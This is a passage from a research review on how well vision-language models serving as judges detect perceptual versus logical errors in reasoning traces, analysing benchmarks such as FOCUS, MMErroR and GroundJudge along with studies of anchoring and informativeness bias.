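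Even so, a judge that checks only the final answer would have accepted all 62 traces, including the 18 with a perceptual error. Its sensitivity to perceptual errors in traces with correct answers is zero, whatever model it uses, because it never examines the step where the error occurred. If a developer then trained a new model on the accepted traces, more than a quarter of them would contain a false description of an image.

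A model can misread an image and still answer correctly. The misread detail may not affect the answer, a later mistake may cancel it out, or the model may guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. Kanade and Ganu tested the effect of question format with a shape-counting task, in which GPT-4o got 23.2% right when it had to supply the number itself and 41.8% when it could choose from a list. They conclude that the model used non-visual cues in the options, but blind guessing could explain the rise equally well. If there were four options, as in another of their tasks, a model that knew the answer 23.2% of the time and guessed otherwise would score about 42%.

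The puzzles were a preliminary study for a larger benchmark of 2,612 questions about computer-generated images. Its tasks come from psychological tests of visual perception, and include counting overlapping shapes, recognising letters against a noisy background and choosing the completed version of a partly drawn figure. Fifteen people averaged 95.8%, while the best of eleven models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 56% on the flat images and 53% on the three-dimensional scenes. The gap grew with difficulty. When matching a group of shapes to an identical group, the better models scored 12 points below people on the questions that people found easy and 45 points below them on the hard ones. The gap's size depends partly on the design, because Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by watching where GPT-4o began to fail. Fine-tuning one model on about 67,000 similar examples raised its average from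 40.9% to 51.8%.

### Does long reasoning weaken perception?

Developers often get better answers by having a model reason for longer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked less well for questions about images. The researchers stopped three small reasoning models, of about seven billion parameters each, at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it fell by more than two points from its peak, which cancelled most of the gain.

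GPT-5 then sorted the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. These shares depend on how GPT-5, also a vision-language model, read the images. Many of the perceptual errors were "recoverable", meaning that Vision-R1 gave the right answer at an earlier stopping point. These made up 32.35%, apparently of all errors, which would be about 59% of the perceptual ones. This measure is loose, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that gets several chances to answer a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right by luck.

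Their most direct evidence comes from "visual anchors", short claims that GPT-5 wrote about each image without seeing the question. Half were true and half were false. For a picture of a bus on a trailer, one true claim was that the trailer was black and flat. The researchers cut a reasoning trace at a random point, added one of the claims and asked the model whether it was true. The anchor score is the share of claims judged correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model without special training for this task, fell as the reasoning went on and ended at about 0.5. Late in its reasoning, the model could no longer tell true claims from false ones, even though the image was still part of its input.

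Mislabeled claims cannot explain a fall to 0.5, because a human check found about 97% of the labels correct. But the fall could occur because a small model far into a calculation answers any sudden, unrelated question badly, even one that isn't about the image. To test this, researchers could insert equally simple questions about the text of the problem and see whether the score on those falls too.

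In another experiment, the researchers inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, and final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. This supports the explanation that the model loses track of the image, but the gain is small, so forgetting may account for only a modest part of the errors. The researchers also trained a model with an added reward for judging the claims correctly, which gave more weight to claims late in the reasoning. Its anchor score stayed at about 0.9 throughout. The model had practised on claims of this kind, so that score alone is weak evidence, but the model also beat the best comparable one by an average of 3.2 points in accuracy on four general benchmarks. Long reasoning therefore does not have to cause the decline.

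Other results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. Kanade and Ganu found that step-by-step reasoning helped when a model could put the relevant detail into words, such as positions in a grid. It often made results worse when the detail was hard to describe, as in matching slightly distorted shapes. They see the same pattern when they compare GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. On the flat images, o3 recognised more letters (54% against 32%) but did worse at matching shapes (66% against 75%). The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

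Working longer also seems to help when the model looks at the image again. Yao and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering. The model trained only on finding buttons and other elements on computer screens, yet it reached about 59.7% on PerceptionBench, level with the best model on the leaderboard (though the settings may have differed). When the researchers removed the cropped images from the record of its work and left only their coordinates, the score fell to 49.9%. With the crops restored but not enlarged, it was 52.2%. Enlarging a crop adds no information, so the model must have had trouble picking out small details that were already in the pixels.

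Inspecting an image more does not guarantee a better answer. In tests on scientific images, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same (60% and 59%), although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Models also often answered incorrectly after inspecting an image at length.

### What to expect of a judge

These experiments give reasons to expect that a judge built from the same kind of model will have trouble with perceptual errors, though none of them tested a judge. Such a judge will accept a false value if it misreads a bar the same way as the model it is grading, and it will reject a sound trace if it misreads a bar that the model read correctly. Wrong rejections become more likely as the number of claims in a trace grows. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of true perceptual claims would flag about 40% of clean traces with ten such claims, if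 its mistakes were independent.

A judge also usually reads a long trace before giving a verdict, and may then write a long critique of its own. If long text weakens a model's use of the image, the judge may have a similar problem to the small model late in its reasoning. But the anchor experiment used the model's own text, and another model's text might have a different effect.

Checking a claim can be easier than describing an image from scratch, which may give AI judges an advantage. The claim "Bar B stands at 45" specifies where to look and what to compare. Models began to do well on simple yes/no questions about objects while they still made many errors in open descriptions. Judges lose this advantage when a description omits something, because there is no claim to check.

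A judge can find logical errors from the text alone, even if it reads the image badly. Judges therefore probably catch logical errors more often than perceptual ones, but establishing whether this gap exists and how large it is requires a test with planted errors of both kinds.

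## Do judges catch perceptual errors less often than logical ones?

The case for expecting judges to miss more perceptual errors has three premises:

1. A logical error leaves evidence in the text, like the contradiction in trace 2 of the bar-chart example.
2. A perceptual error need not leave any, as with the misread bar in trace 1.
3. Judges read text better than they read images.

It seems to follow that perceptual errors escape more often, but the argument also assumes that the two kinds of error are about equally hard to notice and that a judge uses the evidence in the text. A slip in the ninth line of a calculation may be harder to notice than a blue car described as red. On the second assumption, Khanbayov and Kurban cite work by Tiwari and colleagues, which found that process reward models that judge written reasoning respond more to fluent writing than to sound reasoning. Such a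 judge could miss even a plain contradiction in the text.

Khanbayov and Kurban also cite a result from VL-RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers about an image. Most of the judges' mistakes were perceptual, but this doesn't show that judges catch perceptual errors less often. They could catch both kinds equally well and still miss more perceptual errors if those were more common. Suppose 80 of 100 flawed answers contain a perceptual error and 20 a logical one, and a judge misses 30% of each. It will miss 24 perceptual errors and 6 logical ones, so 80% of its misses will be perceptual. To test the argument, researchers need to know what share of each kind of error a judge catches.

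### What four frontier judges missed

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark called FOCUS to measure how often strong judges overlook subtle flaws. They collected 600 questions about images and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a good answer to each. The same model then rewrote the answers to introduce flaws of 18 types. For example, it changed the strawberries on a table to raspberries, and the rainbow sprinkles on some cupcakes to chocolate ones. People checked every rewrite and discarded the failed ones, which left 1,253 flawed answers and 473 harmless rewrites, such as paraphrases. Another 2,363 cases test judges of AI-generated images.

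In single-answer scoring, Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the judge gave the flawed answer the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw both answers, once in each order, and missed the error unless it picked only the original.

| Judge | Errors missed, plain single-answer scoring | Harmless rewrites that changed the score, same prompt | Errors missed, pairwise with named criteria |
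|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 56.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 52.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 56.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 50.0% | 13.7% |

These models were among the strongest of early 2026. With a plain prompt, they missed between a third and nearly half of the errors. For AI-generated images, they missed 46–55%.

When scoring single answers, GPT-5.4 changed its score for 55.9% of the flawed answers and 52.2% of the harmless rewrites. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 58.4% and 56.9%. Much of what counts as detection here may therefore be random variation in the scores. The measure includes changes in either direction. Real errors should mostly lower a score, so counting only drops might separate the two groups better.

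When Khan and colleagues asked the judge to score named criteria separately, such as trustworthiness and visual grounding, the share of errors it missed in single-answer scoring fell to 25–33%. But an error now counted as caught if any relevant score changed, so random variation was more likely to be mistaken for detection. Harmless rewrites also changed the scores more often, in 58–74% of cases.

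Pairwise comparison had by far the lowest miss rates, probably because a judge can use the differences between two answers to see what to check. But pairwise judges also tended to pick a winner when neither answer was better. With named criteria, their verdict stayed the same for only 12–22% of harmless rewrites. A judge could also prefer many of the originals for their style if the rewrites read slightly less naturally.

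Khan and colleagues gave the judges a similar advantage by providing the original answer as a reference, and the judges missed 15–22% of the errors. The standard was also easier to meet, because any deduction from a perfect score counted as a catch. When the researchers replaced the reference with a differently worded correct answer, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, so Gemini had probably relied partly on matching the wording.

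### Results by category in FOCUS

Khan and colleagues sort the flaws into four categories. In single-answer scoring, judges did worst on visual grounding (wrong objects, colours and positions) and semantic interpretation (mood, cultural details and contradictions). They did better on visual reasoning (numbers, the order of events, and cause and effect) and on long pieces of writing. These results seem to support the argument that perceptual errors are harder to catch.

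The categories do not separate perceptual errors from logical ones, though. In one visual reasoning example, a city's billboard promises to increase cycling and walking by 25%, but the flawed answer gives the figure as 20% and recalculates everything that depends on it. This is the same kind of perceptual error as in trace 1. In another example from that category, the answer misreads a station's departure board. The semantic interpretation category includes a "logical inconsistency" in which the answer says uneasy bystanders lean forward to type notes, when in the picture they lean away with their arms crossed. The sentence reads a little oddly, but a judge would need the picture to confirm that it is wrong.

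In the visual grounding category, 131 of the 500 flawed answers also contain no false statement. They only leave out a detail or make it vaguer, as when "orange tabby cat" becomes "feline". A judge that gives both versions the same score may have identified the cat correctly but treated the missing detail as unimportant. The loss of detail is obvious when the two versions are side by side, which may partly explain why pairwise comparison reduced misses so much in this category.

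FOCUS is therefore good evidence that strong judges miss many perceptual errors. Too few of its flaws can be found from the text alone to show much about whether these judges catch logical errors more often.

Khan and colleagues also varied how long the judges reasoned, using the prompts that combined named criteria with detailed scoring rules. For questions about images, more reasoning reduced misses in single-answer scoring but generally increased them in pairwise comparison, where a low or medium setting worked better. Weaker use of the image during long reasoning would not by itself explain this, because it should have increased misses in both formats. The researchers could not see the judges' reasoning and offer no firm explanation.

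### Naming the kind of error

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, label each error by its cause. Their benchmark has 1,997 reasoning traces about images from science, mathematics, medicine and other fields. GPT-5 wrote the traces, each with exactly one error, and experts discarded most of an initial 10,000. The errors are of four kinds:

- 880 traces use wrong outside knowledge, such as the wrong formula for the area of a triangle.
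- 636 misread the image.
- 247 misunderstand the question.
- 234 make a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic.

In the main task, a model is told that the trace contains an error and has to name its kind. In a second task, the model can also answer that there is no error, and it gets credit only if it reports an error and names the right kind.

| | Names the kind, told there is an error | Same, with "no error" as an option |
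|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Grok 4 | 60.2% | 47.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 18.1% |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% on the main task, and random guessing gives about 23%.

Neither column is a detection rate, because a judge can notice an error and give it the wrong name. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported an error and named it correctly in 61.4% of the flawed traces, so it noticed something wrong in at least that many, perhaps many more, and accepted at most 38.6% as correct.

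A judge can also name an error's type without having found the error. Suppose it knows that trace 1 contains exactly one error, and it can tell that the comparison of the bars is valid and that the trace answers the right question and uses no outside knowledge. The error must then be in a reading of the chart, so the judge can say "visual perception" without looking at the chart. Perceptual errors may even be the easiest kind to name this way, although they are the hardest to detect from the text. In an earlier version of the paper, Shi and colleagues report that models named reasoning errors and misunderstood questions relatively well, although these are the rarest kinds. Because a judge can work by elimination, even a full set of naming rates would not show which kind it detects more often.

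The second task offers another shortcut. GPT-5 had instructions to end every trace with a wrong answer, so a judge can solve the problem itself and reject any trace whose answer differs from its own. This works equally well for all four kinds of error, and models could often have used it. When Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview the original questions, it correctly answered 85.5% of those where it had named the error correctly and 74.5% of those where it had misnamed the error.

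Every trace in the benchmark contains an error, so a judge isn't penalized for always reporting one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the second task as a stress test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 61.4% on that task, but would have scored 66.7% if it had always reported an error and identified the types of error as it did before.

Other benchmarks block some of these shortcuts. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier ones such as PRISM-Bench test whether a model can find the wrong step, but not whether it can identify the type of error. Checking only the final answer is not enough on VisualProcessBench (Wang, Gao and colleagues), which labels individual steps, or on the M-JudgeBench pairs (Chen, Yao and colleagues) in which both traces reach the correct answer.

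*Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* introduces PRMBench-V, which has 907 questions with nine types of error for each, or 8,163 cases in all. Every type appears with the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't distort comparisons between types. The best process reward models identified errors with only about 30% accuracy overall. At that rate, judges must be missing many errors outside perception too, unless nearly all nine types are perceptual.

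### Both kinds of error in copies of one trace

Khanbayov and Kurban's GroundJudge test allows the most direct comparison. They plant a visual error in one copy of a correct trace and a logical error in another, so the question, the image and most of the text are the same for both.

Khanbayov and Kurban mainly study a different score, for which they edit the image, and use the logical errors only as a reference condition. They draw no conclusion about which kind of error judges catch more often, so the comparison below is this report's own, based on their published rates.

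The table covers the two larger datasets. One has 100 questions about charts from ChartQA, and the other has 104 yes/no questions from HallusionBench, a collection designed to provoke hallucinations. Each figure is a detection rate in percent, and ties count as failures.

| Judge | ChartQA, visual | ChartQA, logical | HallusionBench, visual | HallusionBench, logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 65 | 57 | 56 | 26 |
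| Qwen2.5-VL | 63 | 63 | 54 | 66 |
| InternVL3 | 66 | 55 | 58 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 51 | 27 | 41 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 47 | 63 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 71 | 62 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 82 | 71 | 67 |
| VisualPRM | 69 | 58 | 89 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 55 | 94 | 7 |

Judges caught visual errors more often than logical ones in 14 of 18 comparisons and less often in three, with one tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a clear exception on charts, where it caught 21% of the visual errors and 82% of the logical ones.

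The count of 14 to 3 exaggerates the pattern, because many of the gaps are small. With about 100 questions per dataset, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 points, if the two rates are treated as independent. Nine of the 18 gaps are that small. Of the other nine, seven favour visual errors and two favour logical ones. Khanbayov and Kurban give no margins of error for these rates.

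The overall advantage for visual errors comes entirely from HallusionBench, where the nine judges averaged 65% on visual errors and 40% on logical ones. On ChartQA, they averaged 57% on both.

Two smaller datasets show the same split. On 22 questions about maps from ScienceQA, all nine judges caught more visual errors than logical ones. On 16 questions about bar charts from MathVista, four judges caught more logical errors, two caught more visual errors, and three caught the same number of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught two of the 16 visual errors and 14 of the 16 logical ones. Sixteen questions is a very small sample, but the model's weakness on charts appears in both chart datasets.

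### What ties do to the rates

GPT-4o's 13% rate for logical errors on HallusionBench is strangely low, since random scores without ties would give 50%. So GPT-4o must usually have given both versions the same score or preferred the flawed one.

Ties are the more likely explanation, and they can give a good judge a lower detection rate than one that scores at random. Suppose a judge scores the clean trace higher in 20 of 100 cases and gives equal scores in the other 80. Its detection rate is only 20%, even though it never scores a flawed trace higher. A judge that scores at random, without ties, would have a detection rate of about 50%. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would be more informative.

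A judge that grades mainly by the final answer could produce ties. When Khanbayov and Kurban plant a visual error, they change the rest of the text to match it, which will often change the answer. A logical error, where a step does not follow from the earlier ones, may leave the answer unchanged. A judge that looked only at the answer would penalise many visual errors and few logical ones, so it would seem good at perception and bad at logic without having checked either. This would explain the results on map questions, where the visual error produces a wrong capital and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 100% of the visual errors but 9% of the logical ones. The published rates alone cannot confirm this explanation.

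The results for VisualPRM fit this explanation. It is a process reward model, which scores each step, so an error in the middle can lower the score even if the answer is unchanged. Its gap between visual and logical errors was at most 11 points on any of the four datasets, and it had no gap on MathVista.

A judge may also detect an error without lowering the score. Khan and colleagues had another model read their Gemini judge's explanations. In some cases, mostly in single-answer scoring, the explanation identified a mistake but the score did not reflect it. These cases were a small part of the total, so most misses in FOCUS were probably errors the judge did not detect.

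Claude's result on charts is harder to attribute to scoring. In another test by Khanbayov and Kurban, each judge scored several candidate traces for a question, and the researchers took the highest-scoring one. Claude's top choice on ChartQA contained a visual error in only 11% of cases, the lowest rate among eight judges. That rate would have been higher if Claude regularly scored traces with visual errors above clean ones, so most of its failures to detect these errors were probably ties between the two traces. But it distinguished the clean trace from the logically flawed copy 82% of the time on the same charts, so its scores were fine enough to register a difference. Claude seems to have scored traces with a misread value as highly as correct ones. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the original argument.

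### Clues, difficulty and artificial errors

The argument's second premise requires visual errors that leave no clue in the text, which test designers find hard to create. When Khanbayov and Kurban gave the five open-weight judges the HallusionBench traces without the images, each judge still detected between 25% and 60% of the visual errors. With the images, four of these judges detected between 41% and 58%, so their rates are weak evidence that they used the images. VisualPRM's 89% is well above both ranges.

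Judges can also favour certain answers whatever the image shows. On the MathVista questions, three of the four open-weight judges tested scored correct traces about 7 to 9 out of 10 when they ended in "yes", but only about 3 to 5 when they ended in "no". If a visual error turns a correct "no" into a false "yes", such a judge may score the flawed copy higher than the original, even if the judge reads the chart correctly. If the error turns "yes" into "no", the lower score will make it look as if the judge caught the error.

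No one has matched perceptual and logical errors for difficulty. In one part of their work, Khanbayov and Kurban replaced chart values with values 25% or 50% away from the true one. If a bar is at 55, a reading of about 82 should be easy to reject, while a reading of 50 would be much harder to catch. Logical errors vary just as much. A test could therefore show a gap in either direction, depending on how obvious its designers made each kind of error. One remedy is to compare judges only on perceptual and logical errors that people catch equally often under a time limit.

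Almost all of these errors are also artificial. In FOCUS, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the original answers and the flawed versions, and it also had the lowest miss rate of any judge in pairwise comparison. It may be the best judge, or it may favour the original answers because it wrote them in its own style, without special instructions.

Planted perceptual errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A model is most likely to misread a chart where it is hard to read, for example where two bars are almost the same height or the labels overlap. A judge that checks the reading faces the same difficulty. A planted error can fall on a value that any model would read correctly, so tests with planted errors may overstate how many real misreadings a judge would catch. The same could be true of logical errors, since a step that confuses one model may confuse another. The effect on the gap between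 catch rates for perceptual and logical errors is therefore unknown.

*ErrorRadar* (Yan, 2025) used real mistakes from 2,500 school mathematics problems, taken from students' work with an educational organisation. Experts labelled the type of each error. GPT-4o, the best model tested, was about 10% behind human evaluators. However, students' mistakes may be a poor guide to the errors of vision-language models, and GPT-4o is now more than two years old.

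These experiments show that judges miss many perceptual errors, but they don't establish that judges generally miss perceptual errors more often than logical ones. The gap depends on the judge, the images and how the test counts ties. Park and colleagues isolate perception more strictly by using copies of an answer in which only the visual facts are wrong. Such a test would also need to include equally difficult logical errors to settle the comparison.

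For a developer choosing a judge, the differences between judges matter more than the average gap. Of the nine judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most logical errors on ChartQA but the fewest visual ones. A developer who tested the judges only on logical errors would therefore have picked these two.

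## Failing to see and failing to use what was seen

Suppose a judge gives full marks to trace 1, which puts bar B at 45 instead of 55. The judge may have misread the bar in the same way. Or it may answer "55" when asked the bar's height directly, but still reward the trace. This second failure resembles a radiologist's decision error, and Park and colleagues call it response anchoring because the judge relies on the response's description of the image instead of its own.

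### Telling misreading from anchoring

Park and colleagues gave judges pairs of responses to questions about images. Each pair contained a correct response and a copy of it with false visual details. They counted an error whenever the judge scored the false copy at least as high as the correct response. They also asked the judge directly about the image, and attributed the error to misreading if the judge answered incorrectly and to anchoring if it answered correctly.

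| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-Judge-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response scored higher | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| Error from misreading | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Error from anchoring | 16.4% | 14.1% |

In their conference slides, Park and colleagues call anchoring the more significant problem. That is fair for Flex-Judge, but the two shares are close for Qwen.

A single direct question can also misclassify an error. Suppose a judge reads bar B as 55 on 80% of attempts and as 45 on the rest, at random, and always grades by what it has just read. It will accept trace 1 in 20% of cases. If it is then asked about the bar, it will answer correctly in 80% of those cases. So 16% of all comparisons would count as anchoring and only 4% as misreading, although the judge's only fault is unreliable vision. Asking the question several times would expose this, because a judge that really anchors keeps giving the right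 answer.

It would also help to know how often the judges answered the direct question correctly in the comparisons they got right. Qwen answered it correctly in about 54% of the comparisons it got wrong. If its rate was no higher in the ones it got right, reading the image well did little to help it judge.

### False details in sound reasoning

Park and colleagues also compared their two kinds of altered copy, with and without damaged reasoning, to test whether judges depend on flaws in the text. A model such as GPT-5 makes the copies by listing three to six visible details that matter to the question, like a count or a colour, and falsifying some of them. Both kinds must end in a wrong answer.

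When the flawed copy contained both false visual details and bad reasoning, existing judges preferred the correct response more than 80% of the time. When only the visual details were false, their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Park and colleagues conclude that judges reliably reject a response only when its reasoning is also bad.

The result fits that conclusion, but a judge that was equally good at spotting either kind of error would also do better on the copy with both, because it would have two chances to find one. A third copy, with faulty reasoning and true details, would show how much the type of error matters.

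### A preference for the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compared two answers about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer gave a name, citing a supposed inscription on a bench. The other gave no name, which was correct because the photograph didn't show one. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, even though the same model, when asked directly, answered that the image did not reveal the name.

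Zou and colleagues attribute such errors to informativeness bias. In their definition, an answer is more informative the further it goes beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To measure the bias, they took pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o then decided, from the text alone, which answer was more informative. (In samples from the two benchmarks they used, people agreed with GPT-4o 91% and 94% of the time.) The bias is the difference between two accuracies:

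*informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one − accuracy when the better answer is the less informative one*

The table gives results for three judges on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy, better answer more informative | Accuracy, better answer less informative | Bias | Bias at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
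| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 33.7 |

The judges' accuracy fell by 40.6 to 59.0 points when the more informative answer was wrong. It fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, so these judges favoured the wrong answer. The bias was weaker in a smaller model, Phi-4-multimodal, at 29.5 points.

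The judges' instructions partly justified favouring detail, because they listed depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy. But the human annotators used the same criteria and still chose the less informative answer in these cases.

More informative answers are usually longer, and earlier research found that judges prefer long answers. To separate the two effects, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding what it already said. They then kept only the pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than five words. The bias shrank but stayed large, so length explains only part of it. The padding may have distorted this result, though, because it went mostly into the less informative answers, and a judge that dislikes repetition would mark those down for it.

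### Judging without the image

Zou and colleagues also tested the judges without the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o chose the better answer 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and two benchmarks, supplying the image never raised accuracy by 5 points or more, and in two cases accuracy was slightly lower with it.

The benchmark itself explains part of this result, which seems to show that judges ignore images. In 68% of its pairs, the better answer is also the more informative one, so a rule that always picks the more informative answer would score 68% without an image. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with images, scored 67.6%. When they rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%. The image also helped more in the pairs where the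 more informative answer was wrong.

A small gain from the image does not prove anchoring either, because a judge that studies the image and misreads it will also gain little. Khanbayov and Kurban raise this problem about tests that edit the image. Informativeness bias could also result from poor vision, since a judge that cannot make out the relevant detail has only the text to go on and may choose the answer that sounds better informed. Zou and colleagues found that the bias grew by up to 18.6 points when judges had no image, and poor vision could plausibly have a similar but smaller effect. To show that judges knew the right answer, they give examples like the park but do not report how often this happened. The rates from Park and colleagues are more direct evidence, but they cover only two models of about seven billion parameters.

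### Newer judges and plausible explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They had 14 judges accept or reject answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations, and 96 of the answers were wrong. Each judge saw each answer with and without an explanation.

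On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, 29.7% of those with a short justification, and 28.6% of those with a reasoning trace. Explanations also reduced how often they rejected correct answers, from 23.3% to about 12%. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

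To help account for unreliable vision, Cai and colleagues also paired the answers with empty filler, because some verdicts will change on a second attempt whatever the text says. Of the wrong answers that a judge had first called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 10% when they came with filler and 36–39% when they came with a plausible explanation. Most of the reversals with plausible explanations were therefore due to what the explanations said. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges more inclined to reject the answer.

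The newest judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 27.1% when they came with a justification. With a justification, the rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of images. There were only 96 wrong answers, so each of these changes amounts to ten answers or fewer.

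GPT-5.4 accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers even when it was shown no explanation, and it answered only 58.9% of the questions correctly. Misreading the images was probably its larger problem on this test.

Most of the evidence for anchoring comes from judges much weaker than today's best models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. None of these three studies includes a model from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. Anchoring may have become rarer since, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro weakly suggest, but nobody has published what share of a current judge's errors are due to anchoring.

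### The dispute over the cause

Researchers also disagree about what happens inside a model when its answer contradicts the image. The visual information may never have reached the part of the model that writes the answer, or it may have arrived and been overridden by something else. Often the answers alone don't show which explanation is right. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models gave the same answer about a visual illusion even after the picture was changed to make the opposite answer correct. The paper lists possible causes ranging from low image resolution to the dominance of language.

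*MJ1* (2026), which proposes a new way of judging, favours the view that visual information reaches the model but then becomes hard to access. It cites a finding that a model which invents objects in a long description will correctly say they are absent when asked about them directly.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of ten open models of up to 72 billion parameters. (By "arbitration" they mean how a model resolves a conflict between the image and its expectations, not a ruling by another reader.) They showed the models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models favoured the colour in the picture over the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

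The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the colour from each model's internal states. The classifiers worked well from a tenth of the way through the model's layers, and they were about as confident when the model went on to call a blue banana "yellow" as when it called it "blue". How strongly a model had registered the colour barely predicted whether it would answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the internal states for a blue banana with those for a yellow one, 60–84% of the answers switched to the usual colour, so these states influence the answer.

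The experiment is good evidence that a model can register a colour and still report a different one. This may not extend to judges' harder tasks, because the height of a bar or a faint nodule may never be encoded as clearly as the colour of a large object. The experiment also set the image against the model's own expectations, whereas a judge faces a conflict between the image and another model's text. When the researchers shifted the internal states of three models towards the image, they removed less than a third of the errors.

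In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 15 open models reason about an image. Partway through, they added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to each model's reasoning and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after the swap. When the request to look again came as a new message from the user, with the earlier reasoning still in place, accuracy rose to 85.4%.

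The model could therefore read the second image but usually didn't while continuing its own text. A model has little reason to expect the swap, because images don't normally change in the middle of an answer. But doubling the weight that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave to the image recovered almost half of its lost accuracy, which supports the explanation that it was using the image too little.

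The result is partly encouraging for judges. A judge receives someone else's trace and an explicit instruction to check it, which is closer to the condition in which accuracy recovered. The risk may return when the judge is continuing a long critique of its own. The researchers could not run the test on closed models, which do not allow this intervention.

In both of these experiments, the models had clearly perceived the relevant part of the image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that direct questions can fail too. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count such features. The models made no mistakes on the original pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers gave the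 count for the familiar version.

The prompt contained no other answer, so the models weren't anchoring on one. Park and colleagues' method would classify such errors as misreading. But accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues removed the background without changing the altered object, so in many cases the models could make out the extra leg or stripe. A wrong answer to a direct question therefore doesn't prove that a model's vision is too poor. The experiment can't show how often expectation caused the errors, because a plain background also makes counting easier.

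Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several matching objects. They counted a response as correct if it listed the options or asked which object was meant. When not required to list the candidates first, the models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. When the models had to list the candidates first, GPT-5.4-mini still gave a single answer in 54.7% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 10%.

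Marking the objects in the photograph did little to help most models, and the five averaged 18.3% correct. The average rose to 89.4% when the researchers kept the marks and also required each model to inspect the candidates and judge whether the question picked out just one before deciding. Since the marks were the same in both conditions, better access to the image cannot explain the improvement. But a model that names one car may only be guessing which car the user means, as a person might, and the procedure may have taught the models what the researchers wanted. The experiment also tested how models answer questions, not how they judge reasoning.

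Together, the experiments support the claim that models often fail to use visual information they have. They don't show that this explains most errors by judges, since none of the four tested a judge. The two accounts may also not be sharply distinct. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) suggests in its title that a model combines image and text as two uncertain sources, favouring one of them. If so, a judge with a faint impression that bar B stands at 55 could answer a direct question correctly and still accept a trace that confidently gives the value as 45. Better vision would then reduce anchoring as well as misreading.

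### Why the difference matters for repairs

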